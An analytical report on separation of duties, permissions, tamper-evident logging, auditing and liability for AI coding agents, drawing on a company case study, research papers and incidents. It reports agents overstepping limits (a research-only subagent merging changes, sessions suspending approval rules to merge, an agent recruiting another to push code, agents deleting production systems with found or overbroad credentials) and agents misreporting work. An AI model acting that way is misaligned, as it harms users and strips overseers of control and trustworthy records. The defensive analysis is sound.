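Tests and approvals protect users only if the agent making a release can't change them. Suppose the agent that wrote the date fix also has administrator rights over the repository. The rules stop it from approving its own change, but it could suspend the approval rule, merge the fix and restore the rule a few seconds later, all within its permissions. An agent should therefore have no permission to alter the controls it works under, and no way to get another agent to alter them.

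### Older forms of the rule

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) includes separation of privilege among its eight design principles. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can hold the keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Another of the principles, least privilege, is that every program should have only the permissions its job requires.

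Saltzer and Schroeder also show why a list of permissions is not enough to establish who can do what. To find out whether a user, O'Hara, could ever read a file, one has to check whether he has access to it, whether he can change who has access, whether he can change who may make that change, and so on. Similarly, a team that wants to know whether an agent can merge an unapproved change also has to check whether the agent can edit the approval rule or give itself a role that can.

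In 1987, Clark and Wilson proposed a security model to prevent fraud and error in businesses. Users could change important records only through approved programs, and whoever certified a program could not run it. On a code platform, the required tests and the merge script correspond to those approved programs. An agent that can rewrite them and then run them on its own change breaks Clark and Wilson's rule. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, point out that the model didn't include the certifier's identity, so an administrator had to remember who had certified what and enforce the rule by hand.

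Later systems used role-based access control, which assigns permissions to roles and roles to users. Software could then enforce the separation statically, by forbidding anyone from ever having two conflicting roles, or dynamically, by letting a person have both but restricting their use. Simon and Zurko consider static separation too rigid because people often have good reasons to do both jobs.

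The simplest dynamic rule only prevents someone from using both roles at once. This wouldn't help much here, since an agent could write a change, switch roles and approve it. A history-based rule sets permissions according to what each user has already done to each object. Under this rule, an agent that wrote the date fix could approve somebody else's change to the login page, but never the date fix.

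Software teams need both history-based and static separation rules. Engineers write some changes and review others, so a history-based rule suits authors and approvers. Administering the rules requires static separation, because an agent that loosens a rule could exploit the looser rule in any later change.

Simon and Zurko add that duties should be separated by user, not just by principal, since one user may have several principals. For agents, this means treating all the sessions that one person directs as a single party, even if they use different accounts.

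### Why instructions are not permissions

Bashi AI's team wrote corrections for its agents into files for later sessions to read, and Manji counts 45 of them between 21 September and 8 October. A mechanism backed three of the corrections and partly backed another seven. The other 35 existed only as text, which had no effect on a session that never received the file. The exact split is uncertain because a model helped classify the corrections and no second person checked the results, but even with a few errors, most would still be text only.

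The subagent that merged two pull requests in August also opened a replacement for a third. It could do this despite its research-only instruction because it worked through the lead's account. The review rule has since blocked unapproved merges into the main branch, but Manji notes that a session with the same instruction could still merge an approved change. A read-only repository credential would prevent this.

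The lead's account could also change the branch protection rules. Agent sessions made every rule change that Manji found in the transcripts, although the transcripts wouldn't show changes that people made through GitHub's website. In several cases, sessions suspended enforcement, merged changes that nobody had approved, and then restored enforcement. Manji describes the later suspensions as deliberate exceptions, so they are not evidence that agents defied the team. But they do show that the lead's account alone could switch off the rule requiring two accounts for a merge.

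*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separates what a model requests from what a system lets it do. Models could request a protected action, such as a payment, and a tool checked for a valid signed approval before carrying it out. When the approval was invalid, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick still requested the action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials. The tool carried out none of these requests, as expected, since the researchers built it to reject invalid approvals. The request rates show how often these two models would have acted wrongly without it.

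The tool couldn't tell whether a properly signed claim was true, so a false claim from a compromised signer could pass. The guarantee that a payment needs several signers also fails if the signers share a credential, as Bashi AI's sessions did.

Instructions are still useful for work that is hard to reduce to a rule, such as writing a clear test. But *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends limiting an agent's authority with explicit constraints that apply no matter what someone has persuaded the model to do. For example, an agent assigned to fix a failing test should not also have write access to the automated pipeline that tests and releases the code, because it could then remove the test from the required checks instead of fixing the failure. According to the survey, nobody has tested how well such limits work in software repositories, where documentation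 often contains real commands.

Several products already have ways to enforce these limits. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) lists sandboxes and permission profiles in OpenAI's Codex, and hooks in OpenHands and GitHub Copilot. A hook is a program that runs at a set point in an agent's work and can block the agent's next action.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) gives an example for Copilot in the VS Code editor. Before the agent can push code to a shared repository, a program called a hook checks that scans for leaked passwords, vulnerable libraries and insecure code have passed since the last relevant edit. If the agent can edit the hook, the check is no more binding than an instruction, so the hook needs the same protection as the branch rules.

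### What an agent can obtain by asking

Restricting one tool may not limit what the agent can achieve. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 configurations of three coding agents. It listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project, and identified the smallest group of participants that could cause each one. A participant could be a person, the main agent or a model that reviews the main agent's requests.

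In OpenCode's planning mode, the main agent can't use the ordinary file-editing tool, but it could still bring about the same 537 outcomes as in normal mode without anyone else's participation, because it had other means, including delegating to another agent. In Codex, the full-access setting raised the number of possible outcomes only from 597 to 599, but it raised the share the agent could bring about alone from 53% to 100%.

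Chen and colleagues distinguish replicating authority from separating it. If a new agent can do everything the first one can, the team has two agents that can each act alone. Authority is separated only when an action requires both agents. They count a reviewing model as a full participant, so their measure shows whether a review is required but not how good it is.

Anthropic learned from an incident that an agent can also gain authority by asking another agent for help. Its incident-response agent could not deploy its own fixes. It could only read production logs, write new documents and post in company channels. Clinton reports that after a model upgrade, the agent, unprompted, used Slack to ask another Claude instance, which could write code, to push a fix. A human review gate caught this, as the company had intended.

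Clinton gives no date and doesn't say how far the second agent had got. Nothing in his account suggests that either agent exceeded its permissions. The first was allowed to post messages and the second to write code. Posting in company channels probably looked like the least dangerous of the three permissions, but it gave the incident-response agent a way to change the code.

Clinton concludes that an agent's boundaries must account for its access to other agents, and that they should limit its access and actions rather than rely on its instructions or on beliefs about what the model can do. In describing the upgrade, he mentions a new model but no new permissions, so a team that had judged the arrangement safe from the old model's behaviour would have been wrong. Anthropic still allows agents to message each other, which is now normal on Slack, and Clinton recommends that they coordinate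 over the same channels as people.

Attenuation alone doesn't prevent this problem because it limits only the authority that one agent passes to another. The coding agent already had its own authority and needed only a request from the incident-response agent. This makes it a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. The request may not include the fact that the other agent lacks permission, since, as Surapani and colleagues note, context can be shortened or lost each time a task passes between agents.

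### A three-agent example

To find such conflicts, a team can work out each agent's reach, which is its own permissions plus those of every agent it can get to act, directly or through others:

R(a) = P(a) ∪ P(b₁) ∪ P(b₂) ∪ … ∪ P(bₙ)

Here P is the set of permissions an agent has, the b's are the agents that will act on a request from agent a or from another agent in the chain, and ∪ combines the sets.

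Suppose three agents look after the export service, and the team's rule is that no agent may both write and approve a change.

| Agent | Its own permissions | Whom it can get to act | Its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | read logs | Coder | read logs, write code, approve, deploy |
| Coder | write code | Releaser | write code, approve, deploy |
| Releaser | approve, deploy | nobody | approve, deploy |

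The second column shows no conflict, because no agent can both write and approve. The last column shows that the monitor and the coder both break the rule. The monitor has no contact with the releaser, but it can ask the coder for a fix, and the coder can ask the releaser to approve and deploy it.

Authors normally ask for approval, and asking does no harm if the approver judges the work independently. But a team can't count on an agent to do so every time, so it is safer to assume that the coder can use the releaser's permissions unless something outside both agents enforces a condition on their use.

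The team could take away the releaser's permission to approve and set the deployment service to accept only revisions that a person has approved. Telling the releaser to be sceptical would only add an instruction and leave that permission in place. With the change, the monitor's reach would be reading logs, writing code and deploying approved revisions, which no longer breaks the rule. The monitor could still have a fix ready for Ana within minutes, but it couldn't get the fix released without her approval.

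The team has to repeat this calculation whenever someone adds an agent or a channel. If an agent with administrator rights joins the same Slack workspace and acts on the coder's requests, the reach of both the coder and the monitor grows, even though nobody has changed their permissions. Violations of separation of duties can span several systems, as NIST warns in its catalogue of security controls, so a review of GitHub's settings alone would miss a route through Slack.

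Some tools check for forbidden combinations while agents are running. In controlled tests, the system in *AgentCap* (2026) blocked both forbidden combinations its designers tried, and all nine attempts to extend delegated authority or reuse it in unrelated sessions. But these tools can only stop actions that pass through them, so a team still has to know which routes an agent's actions can take.

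### What the separation costs

Separate roles mean more accounts to manage. One account per session would be impractical at Bashi AI, where about a month of transcripts fills some 2,240 files. But the lead's sessions had only four roles, so four agent accounts would probably be enough if the system also tied each action to a session. Someone would still have to decide what each account may do, protect its credentials and revoke them when the role changes.

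If only people may approve changes, they also have to enter the approvals themselves. Sessions submitted 86 approvals through the lead's account in 15 working days, so he would have had to enter about six a day, which takes very little time. Reading the changes would take much longer, but a team that wants a person's judgment needs someone to read them anyway.

Small teams have fewer people to divide the roles among. Simon and Zurko mention a commercial security device whose documentation suggested that in a small company, the manager who chose the authorising officers could also be one of them. At a company with three engineers, whoever administers the rules will probably write code too. Manji acknowledges that the combination of powers his account held would be a weakness even without agents, but says agents made those powers quick and routine to use. Keeping administrator rights away from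 the agents is therefore worthwhile even if one person still has too many roles.

Repairs can also take longer. If the export service fails at three in the morning, an agent may write a fix in ten minutes and then wait hours for someone to approve it. Letting the agent restore the previous approved version can limit the damage without releasing new code.

Some urgent repairs can't be made by rolling back to an earlier version, so a team also needs an emergency route for releasing changes. Without one, people are likely to share an administrator's password. A person should open the route for a single change and a short time, and the system should record who opened it, why, and what was released. Somebody else should review the change as soon as possible.

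At Bashi AI, an emergency route around the approval rule became routine. Sixteen of the 17 merges that bypassed the rule in its first days were made under an emergency change that the team had recorded. The record matters because Manji expects an auditor to treat approval after a documented emergency differently from no approval. But the team's merge script had begun to suspend enforcement automatically before each merge, so an agent that ran it could use the emergency route without a person deciding that the change was urgent.

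An emergency route relies partly on a record of its use instead of on prevention. Saltzer and Schroeder compared this to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can get in but can't avoid leaving damage. They doubted that it would work well in computers, because a clever attacker can erase the traces. NIST's catalogue calls for access and audits to be administered separately. An agent that controlled both could open the emergency route and then delete the evidence.

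### Which roles one agent may combine

On GitHub, a code-owner rule that lists only people can enforce the most important limit, because agents' approvals don't satisfy the rule. The list of code owners is a file in the repository, so the people on it should also own that file. Otherwise, an agent could add its account to the list in a change that another agent approves.

The administrator of the rules controls this list, branch protection, the required tests, the hooks and the deployment service's settings. The table's limits on the administrator always apply. The other limits apply to each change separately, so if a team lets agents approve changes, an agent may write one change and approve a different one. All sessions that the same person directs count as one agent.

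| Role | The same agent may also be | The same agent should not be | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | merger, deployer | approver, administrator | Approving its own change adds no second check. Merging and deploying are acceptable if the platform allows only approved revisions. |
| Reviewer | approver, merger, deployer | author, if the review is to count as a second check | An early self-review can find faults, but it is likely to repeat the author's mistakes. |
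| Approver | reviewer, merger, deployer | author, administrator | An approver with administrator rights could weaken the conditions for approval. |
| Merger | author or approver (not both), reviewer, deployer | administrator | A merger should only carry out a decision. With administrator rights, it could merge a change that nobody had approved. |
| Deployer | author or approver (not both), reviewer, merger | administrator | It could remove the check that blocks unapproved revisions from production. |
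| Administrator of the rules | none of the other roles | any of the other roles | It can remove every other limit in this table, so this role should belong to a person. |

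## What should be logged, and how can an auditor test it?

Separate roles limit what an agent can do, but a team also needs to be able to find out later what each agent did. Suppose an auditor asks in March who released the date fix in October and who decided to release it. If the log contains only "export-service deployed by ana", nobody can tell whether Ana ran the release herself, asked an agent to run it, or knew nothing about it.

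### One log entry, field by field

Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposed design for controlling agents in regulated businesses, requires every log entry to include an "attribution tuple", a fixed list of six items:

α = ⟨P, planner, executor, tool, auth, C⟩

P is the chain of principals, from the person who authorized the work through each agent in turn. The planner is the agent that chose the action, and the executor is the agent that sent the command to the tool. The "auth" item is the authority in force at that moment, which is the intersection of everything granted along the chain. C is the set of rules the system checked before or during the action, with the result of each check.

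The person at the start of P may not have decided on this particular release, so the entry also needs a field for whoever did. The model version and session are also worth recording, because an agent can behave differently after an upgrade, as Anthropic's incident-response agent did, and one account can serve hundreds of sessions. Adding the revision and time lets an auditor match the entry with approvals and test results.

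Suppose Ana has approved revision 4f2a and allowed the orchestrator to release it, and the orchestrator has passed the job to a deployment subagent. The entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry for this deployment | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of principals | Ana → orchestrator → deployment subagent | The server that issues credentials |
| Planner | Orchestrator | The system that runs the agents |
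| Executor | Deployment subagent | The credential used for the command |
| Tool | Deployment service, "release" command | The deployment service |
| Authority in force | Release revision 4f2a to production, until 16:00 | The server that issues credentials |
| Rules checked | Approval is for 4f2a: yes. Required tests passed on 4f2a: yes. Build platform signed the image: yes. | The deployment service |
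| Model version | The exact version behind each of the two agents | The system that runs the agents |
| Session | Orchestrator 114, subagent 131 | The system that runs the agents |
| Revision | Source 4f2a, image 9c71 | The deployment service |
| Time | Requested 15:10:04, finished 15:11:30 | The deployment service |
| Decider | Ana, at 14:52 | Her own decision record |

None of these fields comes from the agent's own account of its work. Besanson requires the system to generate the log as the agents run, so nobody has to reconstruct it afterwards.

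The entry should also include the result. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) examined 45 working sessions of a coding agent and found that 40 of its 3,548 edit requests had failed or never finished. A log that recorded only requests would show those 40 edits as made.

When several agents work on a task, the log should keep each agent's entries and attach them to the step that started that agent, forming a tree. If the orchestrator instead writes one summary, such as "the agent decided to release", an auditor cannot tell from the log whether a person delegated that decision or an agent made it unprompted.

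Besanson wrote a program that audits such a log in four passes. For the deployment above, it would check that:

1. every rule that applies to a release appears among the rules checked;
2. the system checked each rule in a suitable place, so that the approval rule, for example, was not just a line in an agent's prompt;
3. whenever a rule was broken, the system responded as the specification requires, for example by blocking the release;
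4. the chain of principals is intact and leaves the agent some authority to act.

The program needs only the log and the written specification, so an outsider can run it without access to the model or its prompts. Its running time is proportional to the number of entries times the number of rules. Besanson has tried it only on logs from a simulated purchasing task, and stresses that a log can pass when the rules are wrong. A log at Bashi AI would also pass if the specification accepted any approval from the lead's account, because each chain would start with the lead whether or not he had made the decision.

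### How often an agent's "done" has evidence behind it

Khan and Kumar K S, who work at Intel, studied how much evidence ordinary logs contain for an agent's claim that it has finished. They used logs from 45 sessions, all of one author's work with Copilot in VS Code between April and October 2026. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human message to the next. For each of the 893 episodes in which the agent edited code, they asked whether it had run any check after its last edit.

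In 224 episodes (25.1%), their software found no such check. To estimate how often the software was wrong, one of the authors read a sample of 30 episodes from each group. The label was right in 25 of the "unverified" episodes and 29 of the "verified" ones. The corrected share of unverified episodes is therefore

0.251 × 25/30 + 0.749 × 1/30 ≈ 23.4%

with a 95% confidence interval of 17.1% to 35.7%. The agent also kept to-do lists. Of the 322 items it marked as completed after editing files, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the completion.

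The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a check. An early version of the software recognised fewer kinds of check and classified 42.1% of episodes as unverified. The agent mostly ran the changed program or looked at the result in a browser, and formal tests made up only 4.5% of its checks. The software recorded only that a check ran, so a failed test counted as verification, but it couldn't detect tests the developer ran by hand outside the tool.

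The corpus is one developer's work with one product, so other teams' rates could be very different. But the study is a good reason to log an agent's claim and the evidence for it as separate entries. An auditor who sees "date fix completed" should be able to check whether a test of the same revision ran after the last edit, and whether it passed.

### What a hash chain proves

A log is weak evidence if someone can quietly change it later. A hash chain makes changes detectable by including the previous entry's hash in the calculation of each new one:

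hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the content of entry i, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, which Soei uses. In this example, with short invented hashes, the service released a revision that Ana had not approved:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:52, Ana approves revision 4f2a | 0000 | a3f1 |
| 2 | 15:10, service releases revision 8d05 | a3f1 | 7bd2 |
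| 3 | 15:12, service reports no errors | 7bd2 | e90c |

Suppose someone later changes 8d05 to 4f2a in entry 2 to hide the mistake. The hash of entry 2 becomes 51c8, but entry 3 still contains 7bd2, so the mismatch reveals the change. A more careful person would also replace 7bd2 with 51c8 in entry 3, whose own hash might then become 2b6e. The chain is consistent again, and only someone who had kept the original final hash, e90c, could detect the change. So the company should regularly send the latest hash somewhere the log's administrators can't alter it, such as the auditor's own system.

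Khan and Kumar K S tested their chain by changing one status in the middle of a log of 42,398 events. The software detected the change, and a full check of the log took about a third of a second. A change would be harder to detect if the person making it controlled the whole log, because they could recalculate everything after it.

A Merkle tree arranges the hashes differently, so that an auditor can verify one entry without reading the others. With three entries, it works like this:

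L₁ = H(e₁), L₂ = H(e₂), L₃ = H(e₃)

N = H(L₁ ‖ L₂)

R = H(N ‖ L₃)

R is called the root. Suppose an auditor has the root and wants to verify entry 2. The company sends e₂, L₁ and L₃. The auditor calculates L₂ from e₂, then N, then R, and compares the result with the saved root. In a log of 42,398 entries, this takes at most 16 extra hashes, whereas a simple chain would require the contents of every later entry. A company can therefore prove that a deployment is in its log without disclosing what its other customers' systems did that day.

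Both methods prove that nobody has altered the entries since someone outside saved the final hash or root. They don't prove that the entries were true when they were written. If an agent used Ana's account to create entry 1, the entry is false but the chain still verifies. They also don't prove that the log is complete, because a release that the service never logged leaves no gap in the hashes.

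To test whether a log is complete, an auditor has to compare it with a separate source. Manji did this at Bashi AI by matching the commits on the main and production branches with the list of merged pull requests. Seven commits had gone straight into the main branch, all in the first two days of the project. For deployments, the auditor could ask the hosting company which images had run in production and look for a log entry for each. If an image has no entry, it reached users by a route the log doesn't cover.

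### Who can write the decision record

The decider field is the hardest to fill reliably. If a session logs "Ana approved revision 4f2a at 14:52", the entry is evidence only that the session wrote it, because the session may have misread a message from Ana or followed an instruction hidden in a file.

Manji therefore argues that a decision record is credible only if it comes through a channel the agent can't use. Ana could approve the revision with a physical security key that she has to touch, on a device where no agent runs. A web form is less reliable if an agent can control her logged-in browser. The record should identify the exact revision, so that nobody can attach her approval to a different change, and state what she checked and any conditions she set.

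The Bashi AI change log, which agents had helped to write, wrongly recorded four merges as passing their tests. Manji used the log only for dates and causes, and checked every result against GitHub's own records.

When no person made a decision, the log should name the agent that decided and the policy that allowed it to, instead of the person whose account it used. Clinton writes that Anthropic's log of each automated approval includes the signals and reasoning behind it. The reasoning is useful for finding mistakes, but it is the agent's own account. The signals, such as test results, are better evidence because someone else can check them.

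### Keeping the log until someone needs it

Logs often disappear before anyone asks for them. Claude Code deletes session transcripts after about 30 days, so by the end of a six-month audit period, the transcripts from the first five months would be gone.

Platform records can be unavailable too. GitHub keeps an audit log for organisations, but Bashi AI's plan did not include access to it through the API, the interface that programs use. Manji could read only the current branch-protection settings, so he had to rely on the change log and on commands in the transcripts to find out what the earlier rules had been.

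On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Only a record of every change to the rules would reliably show this, so saving a daily copy of the settings would not have been enough. A code platform plan that gives access to such a record is therefore worth paying for if a team expects to rely on the rules as evidence.

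A team can avoid most of these losses by immediately copying each log entry to a separate store where agents can add entries but can't change or delete them. Anthropic sends every automated approval, tool call and message between agents to a central security monitoring system, which also raises alerts when an agent acts improperly. Such logging appears to be unusual, since only about 20% of surveyed developers log their agents' actions.

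For most teams, the cost of storage is a poor reason to delete the evidence after a month. Khan and Kumar K S reduced about 76 MB of raw transcripts to a 15 MB log. At the same rate, 1,000 developers would produce about 15 GB of logs in five months, or 76 GB if the full transcripts were kept. A company whose agents run all day would need far more storage.

The content of the transcripts is a better reason. In 16 of the 45 sessions, Khan and Kumar K S found a total of 1,326 records containing text that resembled a password or other credential. Only 44 of these were messages from the developer. The rest were the agent's own messages and tool commands, so the agent was spreading secrets further through the log. If a company keeps all of this for years, anyone who breaks into the log may find credentials that still work. The transcripts can also contain customers' data, and a detailed record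 of how long each engineer spends on reviews may be used to monitor staff.

Soei deals with this by leaving out all messages, commands and file contents and replacing file paths with hashes. A search of the resulting log found no credentials. But an auditor couldn't use the log to find out what Ana told the agent to do, because Soei leaves out her instruction too.

A reasonable compromise is to keep two records. The first would contain the fields in the table above, without any transcript content, and the team would keep it for years. The second would contain the transcripts, with known credentials removed and access limited to a few people, and would be kept until the relevant audit was over. If the first record includes a hash of each transcript, an auditor can check whether anyone has altered a transcript since it was hashed. Personal details can also go in a separate table that the first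 record refers to by number, so that the company can delete them without breaking the hash chain.

### What a SOC 2 auditor asks

Bashi AI was preparing to meet CC8.1, the SOC 2 criterion on authorising, testing and approving changes to infrastructure, data, software and procedures. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria. Each company describes its own controls, and the auditor tests whether they worked.

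Manji worked out which GitHub records would answer an auditor's questions about a change, and what a team with agents should add:

| Auditor's question | What GitHub records | What the team should add |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the change? | The reviewing account, its verdict and the time | Separate accounts for agents, and the session and decision behind each approval |
| Did the team merge the version it had approved? | The revision under review and the final revision of the pull request | For stacked pull requests, the branch each one merged into and an approval of the combined result |
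| Did the required tests pass first? | The revision tested, start and finish times, and the result | A list of what the required check included at the time |
| Did anything bypass the process? | Current branch-protection settings | Every past change to the settings, with its author and reason |
| Who merged it? | The merging account and the time | The session or script that merged it, and the instruction it followed |

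An auditor can answer the second and third questions well from GitHub's data, using a program that checks every merge. By default, GitHub's API returns only the latest run of a check, so the program has to allow for repeated runs that hide an earlier failure. Anyone counting approvals from exported data also has to exclude those GitHub has dismissed.

The first and last questions are harder to answer because the fields identify accounts. Manji proposes to tell the auditor this in the system description, the part of a SOC 2 report where a company explains how its controls work. This is right even if it makes the company look worse, because an auditor who knows that sessions used the lead's account can ask for other evidence.

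The auditor also has to decide which changes to test. Manji expects an auditor to start with what reached production, which at Bashi AI means all the changes in five releases. A team therefore needs to be able to list the changes in each release. The six merges made with outdated approvals into unprotected branches would not be among them.

### How many changes to sample

Auditors rarely examine every change by hand. If a share p of all approvals is faulty, and an auditor examines n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty approval is

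1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To find a fault that affects 1% of approvals with a probability of 95%, the auditor needs 299 of them, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Rarer faults need larger samples:

| Share of approvals that are faulty | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If 1% of approvals are faulty, an auditor who checks a random sample of 25 has only a 22% chance of finding a faulty one. If the auditor instead checks a random sample of 299 out of 30,000 approvals and finds them all sound, they can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% are faulty, which could still mean 300 faulty approvals.

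A company can find faulty approvals more reliably by concentrating its sample on risky changes. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 approvals are faulty, and 80 of those are among the 1,000 riskiest changes. A random sample of 100 from all the approvals has a 63% chance of including a faulty one. If the 100 are drawn only from the riskiest changes, the chance is more than 99.9%. Anthropic weights its human checks of automated approvals by risk, but Clinton doesn't report how many approvals people check or how many turn out to be wrong. If an agent rates the risk, some of the sample should still be drawn at random from all changes, because otherwise people could miss risky changes that the agent mistakenly rated as safe.

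All of these calculations assume that the auditor recognises a faulty approval on seeing one. If the auditor recognises it only with probability d, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ

For a fault in 1% of approvals, the necessary sample grows from 299 to about 1,500 if the auditor notices the fault only one time in five. If a faulty approval looks exactly like a sound one, the auditor has no chance of finding it, however large the sample.

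Of Bashi AI's 263 merges under the strict rule, 71 rested only on an approval that a session submitted through a person's account. A random sample of 25 would contain about seven of these, but nothing in GitHub's fields would distinguish them from the rest. Examining all 263 wouldn't help either, because every one met the rule.

An auditor can raise d only by using evidence from outside the approval record. For each change in the sample, the auditor could look for the matching command in the transcripts, or ask the approver to explain what the change did and why it was acceptable. Interviews should take place soon after approval, since few people remember a small change six months later.

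Testing the control directly is also useful. In a test repository with the same settings, the auditor could have an agent try every available way to approve a change, including through a person's account, and see whether the platform counts any of the approvals. One successful attempt would show more about the control than hundreds of ordinary records. It wouldn't show how often agents had used that route, so the auditor would need to check the records too.

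### What the law requires, and of whom

In the European Union, the main rules on logging and oversight apply to AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses in this class. Four articles matter most here:

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider (the developer) | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
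| 14 | Provider, with measures for the deployer | Design the system so that people can oversee it, disregard its output and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer (the organisation that uses the system) | Assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them from August 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027. For AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

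Article 14(5) is the closest the Act comes to a two-person rule. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face in a camera image, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. They must be natural persons, so a second AI agent wouldn't count. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires the logs of these systems to identify the people who verified each result.

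For other high-risk systems, Article 12 requires logs of events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications or to monitor the system, but it doesn't list the fields to record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or a lack of real oversight. This is a good reason to record who made each decision. It is uncertain whether regulators will read Article 12 as requiring this, since it mentions the people involved only in the biometric case.

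Illinois passed a law in 2026, SB 315, that requires audits of large AI developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first US law to do so. It applies to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. From 1 January 2028, they must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with it. They must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

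The law also requires these developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their own models internally, as summarised in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A company whose agents merge most of its code might have to address that practice in its plan. But the audit covers the company's overall compliance, and the summary includes no requirement that a person approve each change.

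Most software changes fall outside both laws. An agent that fixes the dates in an exported spreadsheet is not a high-risk AI system, and the company that uses it is probably not a frontier developer. Even if the product were a high-risk system, Article 12 covers logging how the system operates, not who must approve changes to its code. A company that keeps the log entry described above will usually do so because its customers ask for evidence, as Bashi AI's did, or because it wants to know what happened when a release goes wrong.

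## Who is responsible when a change no person reviewed causes harm?

A good log records which agent made a change and on whose authority, but people can agree on those facts and still disagree about who should be held responsible for the damage. This happened after an outage at Amazon in December 2025 and after the deletion of a small company's database in April 2026.

### The Kiro outage

Customers of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), track their spending with a service called Cost Explorer, which went down in one region in mid-December. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the interruption lasted 13 hours and came after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes. Kiro reportedly chose to "delete and recreate the environment". *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, The Decoder's summary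 of the newspaper's account, reports that AWS gave such tools the same permissions as the person operating them, and that the engineers didn't need approval from a second person, which such a change would normally require.

Amazon attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026) quotes the company saying that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon also says that no customer contacted it about the interruption and that it now requires peer review for production access.

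Amazon and the newspaper agree that there was an interruption, that an AI tool was in use and that permissions were too broad. Only the newspaper's sources say that the outage lasted 13 hours and that Kiro chose the deletion. Amazon calls the event brief, and its published replies neither confirm nor specifically deny the sources' account of what Kiro did. Several employees also told the newspaper about a second incident, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

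The two explanations of the December outage are compatible, since Kiro could have made a bad choice with permissions it should not have had. A person with the same role could also have deleted the environment, as Amazon says, but an engineer would probably have hesitated before deleting a live system, and the team lost that safeguard when it let an agent act alone.

Another dispute followed in March, after several outages of Amazon's shopping site. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described a briefing note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, said junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that these engineers need no such sign-off, and has publicly called reports of new approval requirements false. It says that only one of the outages involved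 an AI tool, which gave an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Treadwell also planned "controlled friction" for deployments to the most critical parts of the store. Reporters saw the briefing note, so someone at Amazon probably did propose the sign-off rule, but there is no public evidence that it took effect.

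### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings. Its founder, Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups seemed to have gone too. The next morning, customers came to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings.

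Crane blames Cursor because its advertised guardrails didn't stop the command, but he blames Railway more. He says Railway deleted production data without asking for confirmation, stored backups in the same volume as the data, and let any token do anything. PocketOS had created the token used in the deletion only to manage web domains.

In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that an agent used a valid token and that the deletion took effect at once, although customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. He says narrower tokens were available, but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Railway also had off-site copies. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full,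 by 27 April. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made by programs.

The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, puts part of the blame on PocketOS. The company had left a powerful key where an agent could find it, overlooked the documentation on backups, and had no recent copy of its data with another provider. But the site's author also found that even Railway's narrowest token could delete a volume, so choosing a narrower one might not have saved the database. Information Age reports that when critics on social media said Crane had given the agent too much access, he replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it."

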